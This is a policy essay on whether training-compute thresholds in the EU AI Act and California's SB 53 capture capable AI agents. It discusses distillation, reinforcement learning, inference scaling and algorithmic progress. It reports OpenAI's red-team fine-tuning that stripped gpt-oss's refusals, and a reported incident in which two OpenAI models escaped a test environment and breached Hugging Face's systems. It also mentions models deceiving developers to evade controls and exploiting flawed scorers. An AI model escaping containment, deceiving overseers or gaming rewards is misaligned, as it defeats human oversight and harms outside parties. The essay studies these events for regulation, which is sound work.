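Repeated attempts strengthen the case for smaller models. Snorkel AI describes a scaling law that includes the formula for repeated attempts, and says that including it radically changes the best balance between parameters and training text. A training-compute threshold does not reflect how a developer chooses this balance. If a developer halves the number of parameters and doubles the number of training tokens, training compute (6 × N × D) stays the same, but each run takes half as much compute, so a user can make twice as many attempts with the same total.

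The turn to reasoning models has coincided with faster progress. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Reinforcement learning expanded over the same period, so the index cannot show how much of the improvement came from longer reasoning at run time.

### Who can afford it

A model with 32 billion parameters uses about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, or 6.4 × 10^16 for a million tokens. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 160 million runs of that length, or about three million runs of 50 million tokens each. Adding one person's use to the training compute would therefore almost never move a model across a threshold.

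The financial cost is also low. At 50 million tokens, the runs in AISI's hacking tests cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A hundred attempts would cost about $1,000, whereas Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run at the European threshold costs about $7 million.

At the same average price, a billion tokens would cost about $200. AISI estimates that a week of skilled work takes billions of tokens, so an agent that could do the work might cost hundreds or a few thousand dollars, roughly what a skilled person earns in a week. Redwood Research distinguishes between bills that rise because an agent takes on longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, and bills that rise because it uses more compute for the same task. Only the second kind of increase makes agents more expensive relative to people.

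Money becomes a limit when someone needs reliable success on a hard task. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5 percentage points for each doubling of tokens. If that trend continued, going from 30% to 80% would take ten more doublings and raise the price of a run from $10 to about $10,000. A criminal group could pay that for a valuable target but not for thousands of ordinary ones.

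Stopping an attempt earlier and starting again may be cheaper than letting it continue. AISI and Irregular, a security company, measured the cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts. It was lowest at a middle-sized budget per attempt. With very small budgets, almost no attempt succeeded, and with very large ones, money was spent on continuing runs that had already gone wrong. An attacker with a good way to check whether an attempt worked can use the cheapest budget and repeat it until one does.

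Falling prices will loosen this limit, though perhaps more slowly than Ruiloba Portilla's median decline of 73-fold a year implies. A version of the calculation that leaves out an outlier gives 27-fold.

Evaluators pay more than an attacker because they can't stop at the first success. Five runs on each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks, at $10 a run, would cost about $3,550 for one model. If each run used a billion tokens, the total would be about $71,000, and the evaluators would have to pay again for each new model and each scaffold they wanted to try.

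## Can fine-tuning and distillation make a small model a capable agent?

Unlike scaffolding or extra tokens, further training changes a model's weights, and it can greatly improve a small model with very little compute. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the outputs of a stronger model. Before the fine-tuning, the model could solve almost no problems from a hard mathematics contest, and afterwards it solved 72.6% of them. The fine-tuning probably took less than a thousandth of the compute used in pre-training. Agent work has proved harder to teach this way. When OpenAI used its best methods to try to make one of its open models a better hacking agent, the model hardly improved.

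### How the three methods change a model

Supervised fine-tuning works much like pre-training, except that the text consists of tasks paired with good responses. Training makes each token of the response more likely, given the task and the tokens before it. The objective is to reproduce the examples, so training does not reward a different solution that works.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training aims to raise the average score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple version for questions with checkable answers. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and an attempt scores well if the final answer is right and in the required format. The training program then subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts earn one point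 for a right answer and the rest earn nothing. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

If all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from the question. This is a serious problem for a small model on hard tasks. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once in 16 attempts only about 15% of the time (1 − 0.99^16 ≈ 0.15). One remedy, which Wei recommends in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, is to have the model imitate other people's solutions until it sometimes succeeds, and then train it only on its own attempts.

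In distillation, a stronger model, called the teacher, writes the examples. The smaller model, called the student, learns by minimising

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where x is the task, y_1 to y_T are the tokens of the teacher's response, p is the probability that the student gives to each of those tokens, and the sum runs over all T of them. The loss L would be zero if the student were certain of every token the teacher wrote. This is also the formula for supervised fine-tuning, with the teacher as the author of the examples. A developer who has the teacher's weights can go further and train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. But the text is enough, so anyone who can get a model's outputs in bulk can distil it.

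The formula weights every token equally, but most tokens in a long response only affect wording and layout. A student can therefore lower its loss considerably by copying the teacher's tone and format, while still getting wrong the few tokens that determine whether the answer is correct. It may then sound like the teacher but be less capable. A developer can detect this by testing the student on new questions with checkable answers.

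### Small models that learned to reason

DeepSeek trained its large model, DeepSeek-V3, further using only reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had given the model examples of how to reason, but its responses became much longer, and it began to check its own steps and try other approaches. Responses from this model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added more training stages and released the result as DeepSeek-R1.

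DeepSeek then used R1 as a teacher for smaller open models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. The training set had about 800,000 examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey of reasoning models. The student built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while the same base model scored only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning. The smaller model apparently learned more from copying the good ways to reason that R1 had found by trial and error than from its own trial and error.

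Later experiments weaken the conclusion that distillation is better for small models. *DAPO* (2025) reports 50% on AIME 2024 from reinforcement learning on the same base model, compared with the 47.0% DeepSeek got from reinforcement learning with twice as many training steps. A plain version of DAPO's method reached only 30%, and technical improvements added the other 20 points. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning beat distillation on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, and at 32 billion. Which method does better seems to depend on the training questions and on how well the researchers carry out each one.

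Both methods produce large gains in much smaller models. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives average scores on eight sets of contest problems:

| Model | Added training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reinforcement learning, 500 steps | 8.9% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised fine-tuning | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning, 100 steps | 17.8% | 39.9% |
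| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning, 500 steps | 17.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8% | 33.7% |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning produced about four fifths of the gain from all 500. Alibaba had already trained the Qwen3 models to reason, so some of their improvement may come from bringing out a skill they already had. This is less likely for the model in the last row, because it solved almost none of these problems at the start.

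These gains are in mathematics and don't automatically extend to other work. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero, which it had trained only on reasoning tasks, was limited at writing and answering general questions. R1 needed further fine-tuning on other kinds of examples to become a good all-round assistant.

### What the training costs

Fine-tuning takes 6 × N × D operations, the same as pre-training, but with far fewer tokens. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would amount to ten billion tokens if they averaged 12,500 tokens each. On that assumption, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model took

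6 × (32 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP.

Alibaba pre-trained the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for this model. The distillation therefore added about 0.06% to the pre-training compute. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, the compute for the distillation would have cost about $1,300.

Generating the examples also takes compute. The teacher, R1, has 37 billion active parameters, as DeepSeek-V3 does, so generating ten billion tokens takes about 7 × 10^20 FLOP. DeepSeek discarded poor responses, so it generated more tokens than it used, but the compute for even ten times as many would be a small fraction of 1% of what the student's pre-training used.

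Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model has to generate each attempt before it can be trained on it. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes another 6N, for a total of 8N. R1-Zero went through 10,400 training steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. If every attempt had reached the limit, the total would have been about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Most attempts were probably much shorter, so the real figure is likely lower.

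A developer can't keep getting gains from so little compute. Using OpenAI's published results for reasoning models, Ord found that multiplying reinforcement learning compute by 10,000 typically gave the same gain as multiplying inference compute by 100. Developers could scale up reinforcement learning that fast for a while only because they had started with so little of it. A developer who began with 6 × 10^22 FLOP and multiplied it by 10,000 would end up at 6 × 10^26, above every threshold now in law. Only the early gains from reinforcement learning take too little compute to move a model across a threshold.

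### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's models suggest that reinforcement learning can also add a great deal outside mathematics. In November 2026, the company's chief scientist published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use this measure to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate this loss using the example sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If that was 40%, the loss for this word is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, and if it was 50%, the loss is about 0.69. Averaging over many tokens gives the model's loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measured this loss on code from its own projects that it had kept out of the training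 data.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. OpenAI used large amounts of it to train o3 to reason at length before answering.

The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal index, which Kaplan used in replying to Pachocki. A separate index from Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. Epoch scores GPT-4o at 128.8 and o3 at 147.1, a gap of about 18 points. The best models without reasoning training had been improving by about 6 points a year on that index, so the gap equals about three years of progress at that pace.

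More pre-training did not give OpenAI the same result. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, adds that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 on Anthropic's index. If developers had agreed to stop training at a certain loss, GPT-4.5 would have reached that limit before the more capable o3.

The comparison has several weaknesses as a measure of reinforcement learning. OpenAI may not have built o3 on GPT-4o. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guesses in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that OpenAI trained the released o3 from GPT-4.1, a later model. Two base models can predict code equally well and still contain different knowledge, so some of the 22 points may come from a better base model.

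The scores also reflect both what o3 learned and the extra tokens it uses when it runs. Reinforcement learning trained it to use long reasoning, but much of the benefit would disappear without the inference compute. OpenAI has not published o3's parameter count or how much compute it used for the model's reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that two models with nearly equal pre-training loss can differ greatly in ability, but it doesn't show that a small model can catch up with a large one.

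The loss figures may be slightly off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the measured loss even if the model predicts text no better. That should matter less for GPT-4o and o3, which both came after the change. Mowshowitz reads the data as showing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

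This pattern did not last. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement in one period, but that is no reason to expect pre-training to stop mattering.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a more general estimate, based on 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured how well each model's base version predicted text. Among models whose base versions predicted text equally well, the finished models' scores on Epoch AI's index rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the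 period, so about half of the progress came from something other than better text prediction. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured prediction on code, web pages or other text.

This "something other" includes longer reasoning at run time as well as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. Models with the same loss can also differ in training compute, because better pre-training methods can lower the loss without more operations. A compute threshold misses that improvement too, so it may miss more than half of the progress.

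### From contest problems to agent work

A contest problem needs one response and has one correct answer, but an agent has to choose many actions in a row, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes the job about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 61%. Training that makes each step a little more reliable can therefore turn a poor agent into a useful one. For the same reason, a small model that is only slightly worse than its teacher at each step may be much worse at the whole job.

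Distillation is harder to use for agents because the teacher's successful runs contain few of the mistakes that the student will make, so the student gets little practice at noticing them and recovering. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, because the student trains on its own runs, including what happened after it made a mistake. But it works only if the student sometimes succeeds, and a small model may never succeed on long tasks.

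Good practice tasks are scarcer than compute. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on a million agent runs of 100,000 tokens each would take about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP at 8N operations per token, less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train it. A mathematics problem needs only a question and an answer, but an agent task needs working software, tools and a program that can tell whether the job is done. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of these training environments, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents in which its models misbehaved. DeepSeek had a related concern that a model can learn to exploit a scorer's errors instead of solving the problem, so it avoided using a neural network to score R1-Zero's reasoning.

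Further training clearly improved the GPT-4 agents in METR's early tests. But the smallest open models are still weak agents in 2026, even though their developers have already given them such training. In the web tasks described earlier, Qwen3.5-4B rarely succeeded without ready-made code for the routine steps, and the small models that Wang and Huang tested often stopped without producing any of the requested files.

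These results fit the way errors compound over long tasks. A model with a few billion parameters can learn to solve a good share of contest problems, where it needs to find one answer and can check its reasoning as it goes. It has more trouble keeping track of files, tools and instructions over dozens of steps.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI ran the most direct test of what an outsider could do with a model below the thresholds. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which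 are probably better than those most real attackers have.

First, a short stage of reinforcement learning removed the model's safety training by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell close to zero, and it did not become less capable. On a set of questions about making biological weapons, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the expert baseline.

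To improve the model's biology skills, the researchers trained it to search the web while it reasoned and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors for it to find. Its scores rose on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer and partly because it had become more capable. It still fell short of experts at correcting laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's own tests and lower on the others. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models did about equally well on average.

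For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 practice challenges in which an agent has to break into a system or decode something to find hidden text. The model could use a command line and a web browser. Its score on professional-level challenges rose, but too little to rule out chance, and stayed below o3's. The researchers also tested models on five simulated networks, where an agent has to chain many steps together. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of them without hints.

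Distilling agent behaviour from a stronger model did not help either. The researchers had a forerunner of o3 solve practice challenges, then fine-tuned gpt-oss on the successful runs. In case the stronger model's style was the problem, they also tried having gpt-oss put each message into its own words before training, but this made no difference. Letting the model choose the best of several next actions added only a few percentage points. Repeated attempts would eventually have worked, but the researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each.

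The agent failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, made errors with its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, and further training on a few hundred hacking challenges did not correct these habits.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach its "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological threat.

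The experiment is good evidence that a well-equipped outsider could not turn this model into a dangerous agent by fine-tuning it, but weaker evidence about other attackers and models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also used simple scaffolds and did not test agents that delegate work to helpers. A better scaffold might have dealt with some of the failures they saw, such as poor use of time.

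It also tested only the last stage of improvement. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through its full reinforcement learning programme, so outsiders had less room to improve it. DeepSeek's results suggest that the same methods would probably have produced much larger gains on a model with only basic fine-tuning. Within four months of o3's release, OpenAI's programme had already brought gpt-oss close to o3 in biology, although gpt-oss was trained with less than half the compute of the European threshold. In this case, the developer's training improved the small model far more than the simulated attacker's fine-tuning.

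Outsiders can only fine-tune models that developers have released, so the same attempt could succeed with a better open model. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach the "High" level. They recommend research on models that resist harmful fine-tuning and on defences that don't depend on controlling the model.

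## Which capable models fall below the thresholds, and why?

Like gpt-oss-120b, some leading commercial models fall below the American threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

A capable model can fall below a threshold because people improved it with additions that take little compute, or because its developer found ways to make ordinary training more efficient. The difference matters to legislators, since counting the additions would still leave a model that was trained efficiently below the threshold.

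### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the statement in the essay on how developers could pace their progress. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same point on X. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, says McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, and that many of the models took far less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that McCandlish also said the totals include post-training and reinforcement learning. California's law counts these too, so the models seem to be below its threshold even when all of the developer's own training is counted.

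Anthropic did not name the models or give a figure for any of them. "Most" allows for exceptions, which could be the strongest models. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models took more than 10^26 FLOP, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 took less. Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 models above that level, at about 3 × 10^26. If the new guess is right, Opus 4.6, which has a time horizon of about 12 hours, is below every American threshold.

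The disclosure does not show whether the model falls below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since "considerably less" than 10^26 could still be more than 10^25. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's totals include the compute used to train a teacher model or to generate synthetic training data.

California requires transparency reports only for models above its threshold. If Fable 5 is above it and Opus 4.6 is below it, the law required a report only for Fable 5.

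Kaplan also predicted, as 机器之心 reports it, that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limits on the speed of its own research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company could therefore own enormous data centres and never start a training run large enough for these laws to cover. Not every leading company necessarily works this way, and EconoTimes's figure of roughly 10^27 FLOP for the leading models may be right for some of them.

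### Models on both sides of the lines

Anthropic's statement gives no figures for individual models, so it can't be used to judge how closely compute tracks autonomy. The table makes this comparison with better-documented models from 2024 and 2025. Compute figures marked "calculated" are 6 × N × D, where N and D are the parameter and training-token counts published by developers, and they leave out post-training. Most of the results are the share of real software bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, and the last two are METR's time horizons.

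| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 (calculated) | Below both thresholds | 42.0% of bugs |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 (calculated) | Below both | 65.8% of bugs |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Just under 5 × 10^24 (estimate) | Below both | 62.4% of bugs |
| Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 (calculated) | Below both | 23.8% of bugs |
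| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 (published by Meta) | Above 10^25 only | 24.5% of bugs |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | More than 10^26 (estimate) | Above both | 38.0% of bugs |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | At least 3.0 × 10^24 (estimate) | Probably below both | Horizon of about 54 minutes |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 (estimate) | Above both | Horizon of about 1 hour 50 minutes |

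The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 405B, because DeepSeek tested all three in the same way. DeepSeek-V3 fixed 42.0% of the bugs in the test and Llama fixed 24.5%, although Llama took more than ten times as much compute to train. Llama is above the EU AI Act's compute threshold for presuming systemic risk, while DeepSeek-V3 is below it. However, each model followed a fixed series of steps in DeepSeek's test, so the results reflect skill at fixing bugs more than autonomy.

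The other bug-fixing scores come from each developer's own tests, and differences in scaffolds could explain some of the gaps between them. Those differences probably don't explain why Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 28 points higher than GPT-4.5 with less than a thirtieth of the compute. In the earlier comparisons, changing the scaffold changed a model's score by at most 20 points.

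Grok 4's time horizon was about twice as long as that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that Moonshot trained further to reason at length and use tools. But Grok 4 took about 170 times as much compute to train as K2. If the two companies had used equally good methods, Whitfill and colleagues' estimate implies that Grok 4's horizon would have been about ten times as long as Kimi K2 Thinking's (170^0.45 ≈ 10). The comparison is rough because both horizons have wide margins of error. Kimi K2 Thinking also came out four months later, which gave Moonshot more time to improve its methods.

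These examples show that by mid-2025 a model below both thresholds could outperform one above both on a widely used test of software work. We can't infer from them how common capable sub-threshold models are, because the selection is small and most of the models are open ones whose developers publish a lot.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

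According to IT之家, Anthropic blames the compute threshold for this. Another possible reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. For example, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and stealing model weights counts only if someone is hurt as a result. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can trigger a report, but not if it does so during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

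The state's reference to a "reporting threshold" best fits the definition of harm. The compute threshold could also have applied, because an incident counts only if it involves a frontier model. The case is still not evidence that the OpenAI models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A model trained with ten times that much compute could have broken into the same systems without hurting anyone, and SB 53 might still not have required a report.

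California's later proposals also address more than one cause. In November 2026 the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report written with the advice of outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, broader incident reporting, and independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. These changes would address the compute threshold, the definition of harm and the gap around testing. The governor's office says the recommendations follow dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

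After the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047. That bill also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, so its threshold would not have covered smaller models either. But it defined safety incidents more broadly, to include a model acting by itself, other than at a user's request, in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

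### How fast the compute requirement falls

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although it includes better data as well as better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of r each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP at the start will take

C(t) = 10^26 / r^t

after t years. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated r at about 6. They put many models and tests on a single scale of ability, which let them compare models that had never taken the same tests, and then looked at how much compute models of similar ability had needed over time.

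At that rate, a model equal to one trained with 10^26 FLOP takes 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. It passes below the European threshold after about 15 months. The law's figure stays the same all that time, so the ability it corresponds to keeps rising. Other estimates that have come up in this debate give different dates:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time until it reaches 10^25 FLOP |
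|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (Reason Foundation) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | About 4 years 5 months |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 15 months |
| 7 times (Mertens and colleagues) | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^24 | About 14 months |

Reason Foundation's rate, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, matches one that OpenAI measured in 2020 for image classifiers, so it may be too slow for language models. The yearly rate from Mertens and colleagues is converted from the 50-fold fall they reported over about two years for one fairly low score.

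These estimates are sensitive to small errors. Suppose a model's ability rises by a points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and by b points a year when compute stays the same. The yearly saving is then

r = 10^(b/a)

If the saving, r, is 6, then b is about 0.78 times a. If a were actually a quarter lower and b were unchanged, r would be about 11. Researchers who agree on how fast models are improving can therefore disagree a lot about efficiency if they disagree about how much of the improvement came from compute.

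Recent data have added to the disagreement. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pre-training loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives the range of their estimate as four to ten times. Scores on capability tests did not start rising correspondingly faster, and researchers have not agreed on why. The faster fall in loss is not a direct measure of better training methods, because a developer can also lower the loss by using more compute.

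In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the recent speed-up in test scores is new. OpenAI's models caused nearly all of the speed-up on Epoch AI's index in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and the scores of Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Some people credit coding agents for this, since they help Anthropic's staff do research faster. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. If so, each company changed pace once, and there is less reason to expect the pace to keep rising.

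A yearly factor of about 6 is therefore a reasonable rough figure. Even a factor of 3 would cut the compute requirement from 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, just above the European threshold.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

The drift calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in training runs of every size, but some methods help much more in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Switching to a mixture-of-experts design might make training 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 FLOP, but 4 times more efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

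This would slow the drift, because a method's benefit would shrink as the runs got smaller. In Davidson's example, the benefit rises by a factor of about 1.3 for each tenfold increase in compute, if it grows steadily on a logarithmic scale. Reducing compute from 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP would then reduce the benefit by a factor of about 1.5. After two years, the model would need about 4 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2.8 × 10^24, which is still below every threshold now in law. Several such methods together would slow the drift further.

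Davidson mainly asks whether AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone. Davidson thinks methods that depend on scale make this less likely, but probably not by much, because AI companies seem to measure their progress every few months. Measurements that close together compare old and new methods at nearly the same scale. Dependence on scale is a bigger problem for calculations that span several years and several orders of magnitude. The drift from the American threshold to the European one covers only one order of magnitude, so the problem is fairly small there, but it would be much larger for claims about what a university laboratory could do with 10^21 FLOP.

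The benefits also reach different developers at different times. Anthropic's methods help Anthropic first, and other developers must rediscover them, learn them from publications or hire people who know them. For the most capable models, Nesov argues that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods developed since then have made training three times more efficient, an equal model would still take 10^26 FLOP. The compute figure and the efficiency gain are both guesses, but the example shows why a threshold can miss models with last year's abilities and still cover the newest ones.

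backslashN worries about what all this means for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Such agreements assume that nobody can train a dangerous model on the computers left unmonitored. The less compute a frontier model takes, the sooner that assumption fails.

### Additions or better training?

Estimates like the one from Ho and colleagues don't separate better pre-training from additions such as reinforcement learning and distillation. They compare the test scores of finished models, so an improvement from an addition that takes little extra compute appears as more efficient training. If the two contributed equally to the sixfold yearly gain, each would account for a factor of about 2.4, because the factors multiply. Better pre-training alone would then bring the compute requirement from 10^26 down to the European threshold in about two and a half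 years instead of 15 months.

Anthropic's own figures are more useful because they include pre-training loss, which is measured before reinforcement learning begins. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pre-training loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The models had not become better at predicting text, so the gain of about 10 points must have come mostly from later training and longer reasoning at run time. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show the same pattern.

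By 2026, Anthropic's pre-training was improving too:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by only 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score rose by almost the same amount, 4.8 points, but the loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much as before. The first improvement therefore seems to owe more to later training, and the second more to pre-training. The exact ratio between the two drops in loss is unreliable because the numbers are small and rounded.

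Opus 5.5 belongs to a smaller class of model than Fable, but it had a lower loss than Fable 5 had three months earlier. Anthropic has not said whether it also took less compute to train. If it did, better pre-training methods must have made up the difference. An unreleased Anthropic model from November had a loss of 0.225 and scored 186.3, so the improvement has continued.

nostalgebraist's explanation therefore covers only part of what happened at Anthropic. Reinforcement learning can explain why test scores began rising faster in late 2025, but it can't lower a loss that Anthropic measures before reinforcement learning starts. Among open models, Ivanov's estimate is that about half of recent progress came from something other than better text prediction. The evidence from both groups suggests that neither cause is small.

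Counting Anthropic's own additions more fully would probably change little for its sub-threshold models, because their totals reportedly include post-training already and are still below 10^26 FLOP. A fuller count could matter if Anthropic left out large amounts of compute, such as the compute used to train a teacher model. Otherwise, legislators who want the law to cover these models would need a lower threshold or a different test.

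For an agent built on a released model, extra inference compute can matter more than better training methods. On AISI's hacking tasks, using 20 times more tokens helped about as much as using very roughly 75 times more training compute, while two years of progress in training methods at sixfold a year is equivalent to 36 times more. The extra tokens can be used as soon as a model is released, although they helped far less on most other kinds of task. An attacker can also combine the two by downloading a model that better methods made it possible to train with less compute, then running it for longer than its developer did in testing.

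## Can the additions be counted?

Legislators who want to cover more agents could keep the compute threshold and count more kinds of compute towards it. Regulators can count most of the additions to a model, but these take so little compute that they barely raise the total. Distillation is the exception, because training the teacher may have taken far more compute than training the student.

### What the laws count

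California's SB 53 requires developers to add up the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" they apply to a foundation model. A company that builds on someone else's open model therefore has to include the original developer's training. Suppose it takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the result a frontier model. But the statute defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used" or intends to use, and this company used only 2 × 10^25. On a literal reading, the model could have no frontier developer, so nobody would have to report on it.

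SB 53 does not mention teacher models or synthetic data. Scaffolds matter only once a frontier model is involved in some harm. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes damage caused by a frontier model combined with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the damage.

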